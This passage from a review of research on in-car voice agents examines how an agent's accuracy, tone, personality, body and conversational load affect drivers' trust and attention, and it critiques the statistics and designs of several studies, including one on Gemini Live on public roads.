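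With 20 drivers at each level, an experiment like this can detect a general decline but is poor at comparing neighbouring levels. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly as large as the typical variation between drivers. It is therefore hard to locate the point at which an agent stops being better than silence.

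### Is there a minimum accuracy?

The evidence does not clearly support a minimum accuracy of about 70% for releasing an agent, because the two experiments that tested this level reached different conclusions. Kantowitz and colleagues found 71% acceptable, while Jonsson and colleagues put the level at which an agent helps both men and women somewhere between 70% and 100%. Neither experiment tested a level between 71% and 100%.

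There is also good reason to expect the minimum to vary. Suppose that, compared with silence, a right statement helps the driver by an average of G and a wrong one harms the driver by an average of C. If a share p of the agent's statements are right, the agent is better than silence when p × G > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + G).

If a correct traffic tip saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes five, the agent has to be right more than half the time to be worth using. If the agent tells drivers whether they have room to overtake, a wrong answer might do ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and the minimum accuracy rises to 91%. For a warning that wastes a few seconds when it is false and prevents a crash when it is true, the harm might be a tenth of the benefit, and the minimum falls to 9%. An agent that is right 70% of the time is therefore worth using for traffic tips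 and crash warnings but dangerous for overtaking advice. In practice, crash warnings need to be right more than 9% of the time, because drivers who hear that many false warnings will probably stop reacting to the true ones, which will then do less good.

When an agent fails to warn of a hazard, the driver is no worse off than one without an agent, unless they have stopped watching the road because the agent usually warns them. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore do different amounts of harm, depending on whether they mostly give false information or mostly miss hazards.

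Drivers' trust may not depend much on how harmful an error is. In the Seattle experiment, average trust was 68.8 for harmful errors (which described a congested road as clear) and 71.3 for harmless ones, which was not a significant difference. Kantowitz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which unreliable information had a smaller negative effect when it was given as travel time than when it was given as delay or queue length.

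Even the accuracy figure depends on what researchers count as an error. In *On Credibility Improvements for Automotive Navigation Systems*, Schaub, Hipp and colleagues (2012) mounted five portable navigation devices in one car and drove on real roads, with deliberate detours for coffee and sightseeing. They counted a message as false if it did not fit the route the driver wanted to take. By that standard, 43% of messages were false, which would put the devices well below the accuracy that Kantowitz and colleagues recommend. But the driver could anticipate almost all of these errors, such as repeated instructions to turn back after leaving the route on purpose. Only 2% of messages were both false and unexpected. An instruction to turn around in the middle of a motorway would be one of these, and it is far more dangerous than repeated instructions to abandon a planned detour.

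### Do women tolerate errors better than men?

Both experiments on hazard warnings reported that women were more tolerant of errors, but the 2005 experiment had only ten women and ten men in each condition. To support a sex difference, Jonsson and colleagues compared the 70% agent with silence and gave averages of 3.3 and 4.2 accidents, from two groups of ten with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about two accidents, so the true difference could be zero or large. If it were 0.9 accidents, groups of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in three.

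Jonsson and colleagues also found that women drove better than men in the simulator, averaging 27.5 on the index of bad driving compared with 35.9 for men. They take this as a sign that women accept inaccurate information more readily, but the comparison covers all 60 drivers, including the 20 who received no information. To support that interpretation, they would have needed to show that women's driving suffered less than men's when accuracy dropped from 100% to 70%.

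In *In-Vehicle Information System Used in Complex and Low Traffic Situations*, Jonsson and Chen (2007) tested ten men and seven women with an agent that announced only half of the difficult traffic situations. The women drove worse than the men, the opposite of the 2005 result, scoring 43.0 on an index of bad driving compared with 32.1. They also trusted the agent more (40.8 compared with 28.9). The driving result may have reversed because the 2005 index counted speeding as bad driving, while the 2007 index gave drivers who sped more a better score.

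Jonsson and Chen conclude that women benefited most from the agent, because their score improved from 18.1 without announcements to 10.6 with them, while the men's barely changed. The paper's breakdown by traffic makes this doubtful. With announcements, women scored 8.9 in heavy traffic and 9.5 in light traffic, compared with 9.3 and 10.4 without, a much smaller improvement. The agent also never deliberately gave false information, so the experiment is more about whether drivers appreciate announcements than how they handle wrong ones. These results are too weak to justify designing one agent for men and another for women.

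### When the agent mishears

An agent can also misunderstand the driver, which is usually easier to notice than false information. A driver will notice immediately if they ask for the radio and get the heater, but may never find out that the agent told them the wrong speed limit.

In *The Effect of Speech Interface Accuracy on Driving Performance* (Kun, Paek and Medenica, 2007), 20 people followed another car along a winding simulated road at 97 km/h while giving spoken commands to a police radio. The researchers simulated the speech recogniser so that the system responded correctly to 89% of commands in some runs and 44% in others, whatever the driver said. In some runs, drivers also had to take a hand off the wheel to press a button on the centre console before speaking.

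Steering wheel angle varied more at 44% accuracy, which suggests that drivers were working harder to stay in their lane. Low accuracy alone had no significant effect on lane position, but the car's position became less steady when drivers also had to use the button. At 89% accuracy, the button made no difference. The type of error also made no difference, whether the system acted on the wrong command or failed to understand at all.

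Drivers also rated their frustration from 0 to 4, and the most common rating was 3 at 44% recognition accuracy and 1 at 89%. Kun and colleagues suggest that frustrated drivers jabbed angrily at the button. Drivers may instead have reached for it more often because they had to repeat failed commands. If every attempt has a 44% chance of success, a driver needs 2.3 attempts per command on average, compared with 1.1 at 89%. Kun and colleagues acknowledge that 44% is unrealistically low and that they don't know how accurate recognition has to be before the button stops being a problem.

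*Assessment of Speech Dialog Systems using Multi-modal Cognitive Load Analysis* (2009) also found problems with two commercial speech systems then in use in cars. It linked higher mental load to slower spoken responses, worse driving, and changes in drivers' speech caused by negative feelings about the system.

Kun and colleagues' experiment shows that recognition errors can affect driving, but they asked about frustration and not trust, so we can't tell whether trust plays a part.

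### Performance that changes after an update

An agent's accuracy can also change after a driver buys the car, because carmakers update the software over the air. An update that improves an agent overall may temporarily make some of its functions worse, so the agent's past accuracy may no longer be a good guide. When General Motors replaces Google Assistant with Gemini in a car, for example, years of experience with the old assistant tell the driver little about how accurate the new one is.

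Gu and colleagues (2024), in *How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems*, simulated software upgrades with 27 people and a fake voice control system. Each person made three batches of ten requests, such as opening a window or playing music, and was told before the second and third batches that the software had been upgraded. The system responded correctly to 50%, 70% or 90% of the requests in each batch, and each person experienced a different one of the 27 possible sequences of accuracy levels. After each batch, they filled in a trust questionnaire and estimated how often the system had been right.

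People's estimates rose and fell with the accuracy of the current version, but the relationship was barely significant (p = 0.049). It may have been weak because there were only ten requests, so a 50% accurate version and a 70% accurate version differed by two correct responses.

After an upgrade, a change in perceived accuracy affected trust more when people thought the previous version had been poor than when they thought it had been good. If drivers respond the same way, a company would gain more trust by fixing an agent that often fails than by improving one that rarely does.

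Gu and colleagues also conclude that trust depends more on a system's perceived accuracy than on its actual accuracy. This is plausible, since drivers can only react to errors they notice, but the paper reports the evidence inconsistently. In the text, perceived accuracy predicted trust (p = 0.046), but in the results table the same figure is listed for actual accuracy.

They also conclude that the effect of old versions fades, because the pattern of the first two versions did not significantly affect trust in the third. But the same analysis found no significant effect of the third version's own perceived accuracy either (p = 0.5). If it could not detect the influence of the version people had just used, it was unlikely to detect that of a version from two upgrades earlier. The participants also do not appear to have been driving, and a window that stays shut is a minor failure.

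### Does trust recover, and do drivers give up?

Many researchers expect people to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. If so, an agent that is usually right could still lose its users. Suppose each error lowers trust by 10 points and each correct statement raises it by 2. Trust will then decline unless the agent makes at least five correct statements for every error, which means an accuracy of at least 83%.

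In the Seattle experiment, trust fell after wrong reports and rose again after correct ones, though not always to its earlier level. Kantowitz and colleagues found less recovery in the 43% group than in the 71% group. That may be because people who have seen many errors are less ready to trust again, but the design also gave the 43% group less opportunity to recover. In the 71% group, the second and sixth reports were wrong, so drivers had three correct reports in a row between errors. In the 43% group, the second, fourth, fifth and sixth were wrong, so after the first error drivers never got two correct reports in a row.

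Trust may well fall faster than it recovers, but none of these experiments allows a fair comparison of the two speeds. In the experiments by Jonsson and her colleagues, drivers rated the agent only after the drive, so the ratings can't show how quickly trust changed. Gu and colleagues collected a rating after each version, but analysed improvements and declines together.

There is even less evidence that errors make drivers abandon an agent. Kantowitz and colleagues warn that drivers will ignore a very inaccurate system, yet the drivers in their experiment asked for more reports when some were wrong, about 35 per trip compared with 27. They also followed less of the route they had planned beforehand, 48% compared with 65%. Drivers who were ignoring the reports would have had little reason to do either. But they had to ask about each stretch before entering it, and asking was free, so they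 had no real chance to stop using the system. Drivers in the other accuracy experiments had no real chance to stop either, because the agent spoke whether or not they wanted it to, or they had to make a set number of requests.

On the road, people can switch an agent off. Schaub and colleagues point out that a driver who takes a detour has only three ways to stop a navigation system from directing them back to the original route: entering a new route, cancelling the guidance or turning the device off. Turning it off is quickest but also removes the map.

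Drivers may stop listening even to an accurate agent. When Jonsson and Chen asked participants whether they would want the agent on in their own cars, the women did, but the men mostly wanted it off. The men said it could be somewhat useful on quiet roads but distracted them from driving in heavy traffic.

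## Can a voice gain trust without being more reliable?

When researchers made agents less accurate, drivers trusted them less. If accuracy alone mattered, drivers would trust any two equally accurate agents equally, however they sounded. Researchers have tested this by changing an agent's tone, personality, wording or body while keeping what it says the same, or nearly the same.

### Social rules for machines

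Social-response theory, developed largely by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, holds that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. According to *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, they do so even when they know they are dealing with a machine. A driver may resent a navigation system's sharp tone while knowing that nobody is annoyed. A voice strengthens this tendency, and the same paper cites several experiments in which people trusted a system more when it spoke than when it only showed text.

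The theory predicts that trust will sometimes not match reliability. Within a few words, listeners judge a stranger's sex, age, mood and character, and they use that judgment to decide how much to believe the stranger. Some of these cues are informative when the speaker is a person. For example, a passenger who hesitates while reading the map is probably unsure of the way. But an agent can sound as sure with poor map data as with good data, so drivers who respond to its tone as they would to a passenger's will sometimes trust it too much.

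The theory is less helpful for predicting which voice drivers will trust, because its social rules can conflict. People like those who resemble them, which researchers call similarity-attraction, but they also apply stereotypes. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender*, which is about medical phone calls, describes evidence that people link male voices with competence and female voices with warmth, even after hearing that the AI has no gender. For a woman who wants directions, similarity-attraction predicts more trust in a female voice and the competence stereotype predicts more trust in a male one, so the theory could explain either result.

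The evidence for similarity-attraction is also mixed. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a 2000 experiment in which people were drawn to computer speech with a personality like their own, and a 2023 experiment in which researchers found no such attraction when they matched how outgoing a virtual human sounded to how outgoing the listener was.

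### Matching the driver's mood

*Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment on voices and driving. Forty adults watched about five minutes of film and television clips, which were happy for half of them and sad or disturbing for the rest. They then drove for about 15 minutes in a PlayStation game with a steering wheel and pedals. As they drove, a recorded woman's voice made 36 remarks, such as asking whether the lanes were a little too narrow. Half the drivers in each mood heard an energetic, happy voice and the other half heard a subdued, sad one, but the words were the same for everyone.

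Drivers whose mood matched the voice (happy drivers with an energetic voice, or upset drivers with a subdued one) had fewer than half as many accidents as the others. They also talked to the voice more and rated themselves as more alert.

The accident result is weaker than reported. Jonsson and colleagues report an interaction of F(1,36) = 4.10 with a p-value below 0.05, but that F gives a p-value of 0.0503, just above the threshold. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about zero to about twice the observed difference. The drivers also had to honk whenever they heard a horn, as a test of attention. Matched drivers tended to respond faster, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

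Everyone in the experiment heard a voice, so we can't tell whether a matching voice prevented accidents or a clashing one caused them. If clashing voices caused accidents, a neutral voice or silence might be as safe as a matching one. People may also take more risks in a PlayStation game than on a road.

Jonsson and colleagues did not measure trust in this experiment. Their questionnaire asked drivers how alert, careful, safe and confident they felt, which mostly concerns the drivers themselves. At most, the results show that changing a voice can affect driving even when its words stay the same, but they can't show whether trust was the reason.

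Jonsson and colleagues conclude that cars should detect a driver's mood and adapt the voice to it, though slowly enough that the voice doesn't seem erratic. Even if the effect is real, this would only work with good mood detection. If drivers were cheerful on 80% of trips, a voice that was always energetic would match their mood on those trips, so a car that adapted its voice would have to judge mood correctly on more than 80% of trips to do better. It could do worse, for example by mistaking a tired driver's flat voice for sadness.

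### Personality on real roads

In *At Your Service*, Braun, Mainz and colleagues (2019) studied personality rather than mood, and did so in real traffic rather than in a game. They designed a neutral assistant, Default, and four with more character: a witty Friend, an Admirer, a caring Aunt and a deferential Butler. An actress recorded all five. The characters gave the same information at the same length but differed in wording and intonation.

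Fifty-five BMW employees, 45 of them men, drove a 22 km round trip in and around Munich. Each drove one way with Default and the other way with the character that best fitted their answers to a personality questionnaire. A researcher in the back seat played the recordings at suitable moments, for instance to announce a speed limit at roadworks or offer to park the car. After each ride, drivers answered one question about trust and others about liking and workload. Only three drivers got the Admirer, so Braun and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

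| Character | How outgoing it seemed (0 to 100) | Trust (−3 to +3) | Liking (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.5 | 2.21 | 1.94 |
| Butler | 56.3 | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| Aunt | 66.3 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Friend | 73.8 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Drivers trusted Default significantly more than each of the other three characters. Since all four gave the same information, the difference of more than two points between Default and Friend can't be due to reliability. Some drivers must have trusted one of the voices too much or too little.

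Trust also fell steadily as the characters became more outgoing. This doesn't establish that being outgoing lowered trust, because there were only four characters, they differed in other ways, and each went to people with a different personality. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that a friendlier voice always earns more trust. Drivers trusted the Butler fairly well but were indifferent to its company, which again shows that trust and liking can differ. A single question can't show whether cognitive or affective trust changed.

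Braun and colleagues emphasise instead that drivers trusted a personalised character more than Default when it correctly matched their personality. However, they counted a match as correct if the driver later picked that character as their favourite. Only 16 of the 55 drivers did so, while 27 preferred Default and 12 chose a character they had not driven with. The comparison therefore shows that drivers who liked their personalised character best also trusted it more than Default, which could have happened even if the characters had been assigned at random.

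There is some evidence that the questionnaire worked. Of the 28 drivers who preferred a character to Default, 16 chose the one the questionnaire had picked for them, compared with about seven expected by chance. But they had driven only with that character and had heard just a few sentences from the other three, so they may have preferred it because it was familiar. Better evidence that similarity mattered is that the drivers who chose the Friend were significantly more extraverted than the rest. Later papers tend to repeat the main claim without these doubts. For example, *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* cites the experiment as showing that drivers trust an assistant more when its personality matches theirs.

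Braun and colleagues did not measure how well people drove. Drivers reported similar workload with every character, which Braun's team took as a sign that personality does not impair driving. This is a reasonable first check, but people can drive worse without noticing any extra effort.

In interviews, the drivers said they wanted short, serious statements for functions that affect driving, but accepted more personality when they asked about sights or whether the lights were on at home. Some wanted the assistant to answer an order to turn off sport mode with "okay" instead of "deactivating sports mode". The shorter answer is less irritating, but it doesn't confirm which command the assistant recognized, so the driver would have to discover a mistake some other way.

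### Voices that resemble the driver

A voice can also resemble the driver in sex or age. In *Voice Similarity and its Impact on Cognitive and Affective Trust* (2025), a team led by Qiaoning Zhang had more than 300 American drivers watch six short online videos in which a voice explained what a self-driving car was doing. The drivers rated their trust after each video.

Cognitive and affective trust both rose when the voice matched the viewer's sex and fitted traditional gender roles, according to *Sound familiar?* (2025), a University of Michigan summary of the research. A voice that matched the viewer's sex but not those roles mainly raised affective trust. Similarity in age also mostly affected the emotional bond.

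The increase in cognitive trust is the more worrying result, because a voice like the owner's does not make a car drive better. Viewers who rated the car as more capable were treating the voice as evidence about the driving. However, they had nothing at stake and did not have to decide whether to take the wheel. Their ratings may be a first impression that would fade after a few weeks of watching the car handle real junctions.

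Resemblance also affects trust outside cars. Scimex's *We're more likely to trust an AI voice that sounds like us* describes online experiments in which people rated an AI voice as more trustworthy and likeable when it was similar to their own. A voice designed to sound like an average person's did not get this benefit, so the effect seems to depend on the listener.

The sex of a voice may also affect how people respond to its mistakes. *Beyond the Machine*, a review of research on human-like AI, reports that people forgive errors more readily in female virtual assistants than in male ones. If drivers do the same, a female voice could lose less trust than a male voice after giving the same wrong direction, and drivers would keep following it for longer. Carmakers that choose a female voice because customers find it pleasant could therefore make overtrust more likely without meaning to.

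### A face and a body

Some cars give the agent a face. The Chinese carmaker NIO puts a small round head on the dashboard, and its competitor XiaoPeng shows a full figure on the screen. In *Driving With Agents*, Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2022) tested agents like these with 116 people, whose average age was about 23. The agent was either a head alone or a full figure with arms and legs, and it appeared either on the screen or as a physical object on the dashboard. Drivers spent about ten minutes in a simulator, asking the agent to find music, change the route and send a message to a friend. A hidden experimenter controlled the replies, and the voice, tasks and facial expressions were the same for everyone.

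Neither the more human shape nor the physical object changed trust on average, but the combination of the two did. Drivers rated their cognitive trust in the full figure significantly higher when it was on the screen (6.38 out of 7) than when it stood on the dashboard (5.90). Their ratings for the head alone did not differ significantly between the screen (6.10) and the dashboard (6.31).

Affective trust followed the same pattern. The interaction was significant for both affective trust (p = 0.022) and cognitive trust (p = 0.024), although Cheng and colleagues say in their discussion that only cognitive trust was affected. The effects were small compared with the overall level of trust, and even the least trusted version of the agent scored well above the middle of the scale.

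Cheng and colleagues suggest that a complete figure on the dashboard feels like another person who wants a say in the driving, so drivers feel less in control and trust the agent less. Drivers who felt less in control did report less trust. But they answered both sets of questions at the same time, after the drive, so distrust of the agent could also have made them feel less in control.

The full human-like figure raised cognitive trust among people who knew little about in-car systems, but had no effect on those who knew them well. Because of how Cheng and colleagues set up the analysis, this result strictly applies only to the agents on the screen. Still, it makes sense that people judge by appearances when they have little else to go on, and these drivers are also the least able to notice when an agent can't handle a task.

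Cheng and colleagues measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane and found no significant difference between any of the versions. Trust had little chance to affect steering, because the drive lasted only ten minutes, involved a few simple requests, and didn't require drivers to act on anything the agent told them about the road.

### Blame, style and small talk

An agent can also word the same warning in different ways. In *Don't Blame me I am Only the Driver* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2004), 36 people drove in a PlayStation game while a man's voice gave 21 warnings. A third of them heard warnings that blamed the driver ("You are driving too fast"), another third heard warnings that used "we" instead, and the rest heard warnings that blamed the road ("These curves require slow speed").

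Drivers whose voice agent blamed the road were quickest to say "honk" when they heard a horn. They were even quicker than people driving in silence, which is surprising because a talking agent would usually be expected to take up some attention. But average response times were all between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, so the gain was at most 0.2 seconds, or less than six metres of travel at 100 km/h. The test also measured attention to sounds, not steering or braking.

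These drivers also rated the agent's quality highest, significantly higher than drivers who heard themselves blamed did. The rating averaged scores for words such as "reliable" and "intelligent" with scores for "friendly" and "fun", so it doesn't separate trust from liking. Drivers who heard themselves blamed also liked the car less.

Jonsson and colleagues present this as an effect of wording alone, but the warnings also differed in accuracy. The game played them at random, so a slow driver could be wrongly told "You are driving too fast", while "This road is easy to handle at slow speeds" would have been true at any speed. Drivers may have preferred the agent that blamed the road because it was tactful, or because it was hardly ever wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give each warning only when the driver's behavior warranted it.

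Delivery can also affect stress. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people in a simulator heard spoken reminders in different pitches and styles. A "frozen" style (the paper's term) combined with an alto pitch caused more stress and mental load. A carmaker could therefore make an agent more tiring to listen to without changing the information it gives.

When an agent starts conversations, what it talks about can also affect how drivers feel. *An Exploratory Study on the Impacts of Voice-Based Conversational Agents* (Shin, Ko and colleagues, 2025) compared four agents in a simulator: one made small talk, one talked about tasks, one did both and one did neither. Small talk made drivers feel closer to the agent, while the agent that talked only about tasks made them feel more pressured. Experienced drivers liked small talk as a way to avoid boredom or sleepiness, but novices preferred the agent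 with neither kind of talk, perhaps because they had less attention to spare.

Drivers can feel close to an agent, which is part of affective trust, without believing that it is right. In the simulator experiment, drivers felt more affective trust in a ChatGPT-based agent than in a scripted one, but this result is similarly hard to interpret because the two agents also said different things.

### Should carmakers personalise the voice?

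One argument in favour is that people are more likely to use an assistant they like. Braun and colleagues hope this would reduce the load on drivers, who could speak instead of searching through on-screen menus. Another argument is that company may help keep drivers awake on a long, dull road, but the evidence for this is thin. In the mood experiment, drivers with matching voices felt more alert but did not respond significantly faster to the horn. The experienced drivers whom Shin and colleagues tested reported their preferences, which do not show whether company would keep them awake.

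The main objection to a more appealing voice is that it raises trust without giving drivers a reason for it. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes earlier arguments that affective trust can be independent of reliability, so that people keep trusting a system even when they judge that they shouldn't. A driver who is fond of an agent might keep following its directions after several wrong turns.

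None of the manual-driving experiments described here directly tested whether a voice can gain trust without being more reliable, because none varied voice and accuracy separately. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* varied both emotion and reliability, but in cars that drove themselves. People may also say they trust an agent more without relying on it more. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment outside driving in which people reported more trust in a more human-like agent but were no more likely to take its advice.

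If a voice does change what drivers do, the change may be good or bad depending on the task. Suppose a driver follows 60% of an agent's statements, and a new voice raises this to 80%. The driver can't tell from the voice which statements are right, so the increase applies equally to right and wrong ones. If the agent is right 70% of the time, the driver will follow 14 more right statements and 6 more wrong ones for every 100 the agent makes.

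If the statements are traffic tips that each save five minutes when right and waste five when wrong, the new voice saves 40 minutes in total. But if they are about whether there is room to overtake, and a wrong one does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the harm from the 6 extra mistakes is more than four times the benefit of the 14 extra successes. An appealing voice therefore helps only when the agent is already accurate enough to be better than silence, and is dangerous otherwise.

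But the same voice usually handles both kinds of question. Carmakers could use different voices for different tasks, and the drivers in Munich more or less asked for this when they wanted a serious tone for driving functions and a livelier one for everything else. However, Default was both the least outgoing voice and the one they trusted most. Using it for driving functions would put the most trusted voice on the tasks where mistakes are most serious, which is only a good idea if the agent is very reliable at those tasks.

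## How much attention does talking to the car take?

Talking to a voice agent takes attention whether or not the driver trusts it. Even a driver whose trust matches the agent's reliability can miss a brake light while working out how to phrase a question. So if people drive better or worse with an agent, the cause may be the conversation rather than trust.

### Why speech loads the mind

Speech leaves the eyes free to watch the road, which is the main argument for voice control. But Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* that two tasks may compete for a general supply of attention without competing for the eyes, as counting aloud and driving did in Merat and Jamson's experiment.

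Some parts of a conversation take more attention than others. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes a scale of mental load from 1 (driving with no other task) to 5 (driving while doing a hard memory task). In the researchers' earlier experiments, listening to spoken messages rated about 2, and composing replies raised the load to about 3, even though the system never misheard a word. Drivers probably have more attention to spare while listening to an agent's answer than while deciding what to ask.

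### Gemini Live on public roads

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested people who talked to Google's Gemini Live while driving a Chevrolet around Bowie, Maryland. The route took about 72 minutes, avoided highways and had a top speed limit of 72 km/h. For the Detection Response Task, a device on the driver's collarbone buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a switch. A response counted if it came between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the buzz started.

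The drivers did five activities. As a baseline, they followed silent map directions on the car's screen for five minutes. They also made hands-free calls of about 90 seconds to a researcher, asked Gemini single questions (about 35 seconds each), and had longer conversations with it (just over two minutes on average). In a memory task, they judged whether sums such as "6/3 + 1 = 3" were correct while remembering a list of words. The map directions stayed on the screen throughout.

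| Activity | Signals missed | Average glance at screen | Total time looking at screen | Average look at road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map directions only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Single exchange with Gemini | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Long conversation with Gemini | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

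Drivers missed significantly more signals in each of the other four activities than with map directions alone. When they did respond, they took an average of 0.89 seconds with map directions, and significantly longer in long conversations (0.99 seconds) and the memory task (1.03 seconds). They were not significantly slower during calls or single exchanges, but response times are less informative here because they leave out the many signals that drivers missed.

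Misses and response times did not rise as conversations went on, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes.

Monk and colleagues conclude that talking to Gemini is about as demanding as a hands-free call and less demanding than the memory task. They say this supports using such agents on the road. The evidence that talking to Gemini is less demanding than the memory task is better for long conversations than for single exchanges, in which drivers did not miss significantly fewer signals than in the memory task. The comparison with calls is also imprecise. Based on the reported figures, drivers in single exchanges might miss anywhere from about 4 percentage points fewer signals than on a call to about 7 points more. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the Detection Response Task is poor at separating moderately demanding activities, so a real difference could go undetected.

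The 14 points measured here may also understate how much a conversation with Gemini adds compared with driving on a familiar road. Drivers missed more than a quarter of the signals with map directions alone, perhaps because following a silent map takes attention too.

Monk and colleagues judged the glances against the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) guidelines for car screens, which set limits of two seconds for a glance away from the road and 12 seconds in total for a task. Average glances were far below two seconds in every activity, although an average of 0.7 seconds doesn't rule out some dangerously long ones. Drivers spent the least total time looking at the screen in single exchanges, but these were also very short. Looking at the screen took up about 16% of each single exchange, compared with about 8% of a long conversation. One likely reason is that drivers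 had to tap the screen twice to start talking to Gemini, however short the conversation. Prior trust in an agent may also affect how often drivers look at its screen.

Single exchanges with Gemini met the 12-second limit, which at least 85% of drivers have to meet, but long conversations did not. Monk and colleagues argue that this failure matters little, because drivers in long conversations looked at the road for more than six seconds on average between glances away, long enough to rebuild their picture of the traffic. In single exchanges, they looked at the road for only 3.9 seconds between glances, which is too short by that standard.

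Monk and colleagues' results probably come from 24 drivers, though the number isn't entirely clear. They recruited 32 people and excluded six, for reasons such as poor driving and equipment failure, which leaves 26. But they describe a balanced sample of three men and three women in each of four age groups, which makes 24, their target.

All the participants were 60 or younger, already used a voice assistant at least three times a week, and practised each activity before the test. Some still talked over Gemini at first, so people new to voice assistants would probably find it harder to use.

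The conditions were also favourable. The researchers paused conversations and calls during unexpected events, such as a learner stopping suddenly in front of the car. When a problem such as a lost connection spoiled a trial, they replaced it with a practice trial. On an ordinary trip, a driver whose assistant stops responding might stare at the screen to find out why, but the study's results would mostly exclude that.

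Two of the five authors work for Google, which also paid for the study, helped plan it and had a say in whether to publish it. The measurements may still be right, but an independent team should repeat them.

The study can't show how trust relates to driving, because neither trust nor control of the car was a main outcome. In the question closest to trust, drivers rated whether Gemini had done what they wanted, and the median rating was 5 out of 5.

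### Older voice systems

The 2016 study by Strayer and colleagues, which tested an earlier generation of voice systems, was less reassuring. In it, 257 people each drove one of ten 2015-model cars through residential streets at up to 40 km/h, using voice commands to make calls and tune the radio. They pressed a switch whenever a small light came on at the edge of their vision, and rated their own workload afterwards. On the scale from 1 to 5, the voice systems averaged 3.34, ranging from 2.37 for the Chevrolet Equinox to 4.57 for the Mazda 6.

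Practice helped only a little. After five days with the car at home, drivers still responded to the light 41.8% more slowly while using the voice system than while only driving. Systems that were hard to use on the first day were still relatively hard on the last. The voice systems also slowed older drivers more than younger ones.

Drivers were slower to respond for up to 27 seconds after they finished using the system, long enough for a car at 40 km/h to travel 300 metres. Strayer and colleagues fitted a curve to the response times, which falls from about 800 milliseconds just after the task to about 530 milliseconds 27 seconds later. Most of the slowdown was gone after 15 seconds, and with so many participants even a small remaining effect was statistically significant. But if Gemini has a similar after-effect, a 35-second exchange could affect a driver for about a minute. Monk and colleagues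 did not report how quickly their drivers recovered.

Strayer and colleagues warn against using voice systems indiscriminately while driving, whereas Monk and colleagues support their use, but their measurements differ less than their conclusions. If we put Monk's missed signals on a scale like Strayer's, with map directions as 1 and the memory task as 5, a long conversation with Gemini scores 1 + 4 × (43.0 − 28.7) ÷ (52.3 − 28.7), or about 3.4. This comparison is rough because the baselines differ and Strayer's scores also include drivers' own ratings, but it suggests that the two teams disagree mainly about how much load is acceptable. Monk and colleagues accept the load of a hands-free call because they judge such calls to be low-risk.

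Generative agents may be easier to talk to than older assistants. In earlier experiments by Strayer and colleagues, phone calls rated about 2, but Siri rated above 4, and drivers crashed twice in a simulator while using it. Siri often needed exact phrasing, and drivers who made a mistake while dictating a message had to start again. A laboratory system that never misheard rated only 3. Replacing a synthetic voice with a human one made no consistent difference, so understanding the driver seems to matter more than sounding natural. An agent that copes with loose phrasing might be no harder to talk to than a person on the phone, as Monk's results suggest. But Monk and colleagues did not test an older assistant, so their results don't show whether Gemini is an improvement.

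Reliability can therefore affect driving without affecting trust. If drivers trust an accurate agent more and drive better with it, they may be driving better simply because they don't have to repeat themselves.

### Voice or touchscreen?

Drivers usually look away from the road for less time when they use voice than when they use a screen, but voice isn't always quicker. In *Considering Self-Report in the Interpretation of Objective Performance Data*, Mehler, Reimer and colleagues compared the two methods with 80 drivers on real highways, half in a 2013 Chevrolet and half in a 2013 Volvo. Calling a contact in the Chevrolet took 22 seconds by voice, with 3.3 seconds looking away from the road, and 26 seconds by hand, with 13.6 seconds looking away. In the Volvo, which prompted for one piece of information at a time, the call took 38 seconds by voice, with 10.2 seconds looking away, and 33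 seconds by hand, with 16.4 seconds looking away. Entering an address by voice took more than a minute in both cars, and drivers looked away for longer than NHTSA's 12-second guideline.

The drivers' opinions did not match these results. Those in the Volvo were more likely to say the voice system let them keep their eyes on the road, although they looked away about three times as long during voice calls as those in the Chevrolet. They also said the experience had made them trust new car technology more. Mehler and colleagues suggest that recognition errors explain part of the difference. When drivers entered addresses, these errors occurred 31.7% of the time in the Chevrolet and 4.2% of the time in the Volvo. The Volvo's more luxurious image may also have contributed.

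In the 2019 study, Strayer and colleagues tested 120 people in 40 cars, with each person driving five of the cars on average. They scored visual demand on a scale where 0 was driving with no other task and 1 was driving while searching for targets on a screen. Voice scored 0.77 and the central touchscreen 1.49. Voice was also slightly less demanding mentally, but tasks took longer, at about 30 seconds by voice and 21 by touchscreen.

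Strayer and colleagues then averaged the scores for visual, mental and self-rated demand and multiplied the result by the time taken. On this overall measure, voice scored as more demanding than the touchscreen. But the ranking is fragile, because multiplying the published averages gives nearly equal totals, with voice slightly lower. The formula also weights visual and mental demand equally. If looking away from the road is more dangerous than thinking about something else, the touchscreen should score worse.

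Frank (2026), in *Hey! Pay Attention! Drivers Find Multitasking Tough When Using Touchscreens, Says Study*, reports that 16 drivers in a University of Washington simulator weaved 41.9% more while using a touchscreen. This is a good reason to avoid touchscreens, but not to use voice for every task. Strayer and colleagues point out that pressing a button for two seconds is often better than answering questions for 20 seconds.

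### Limits for voice agents

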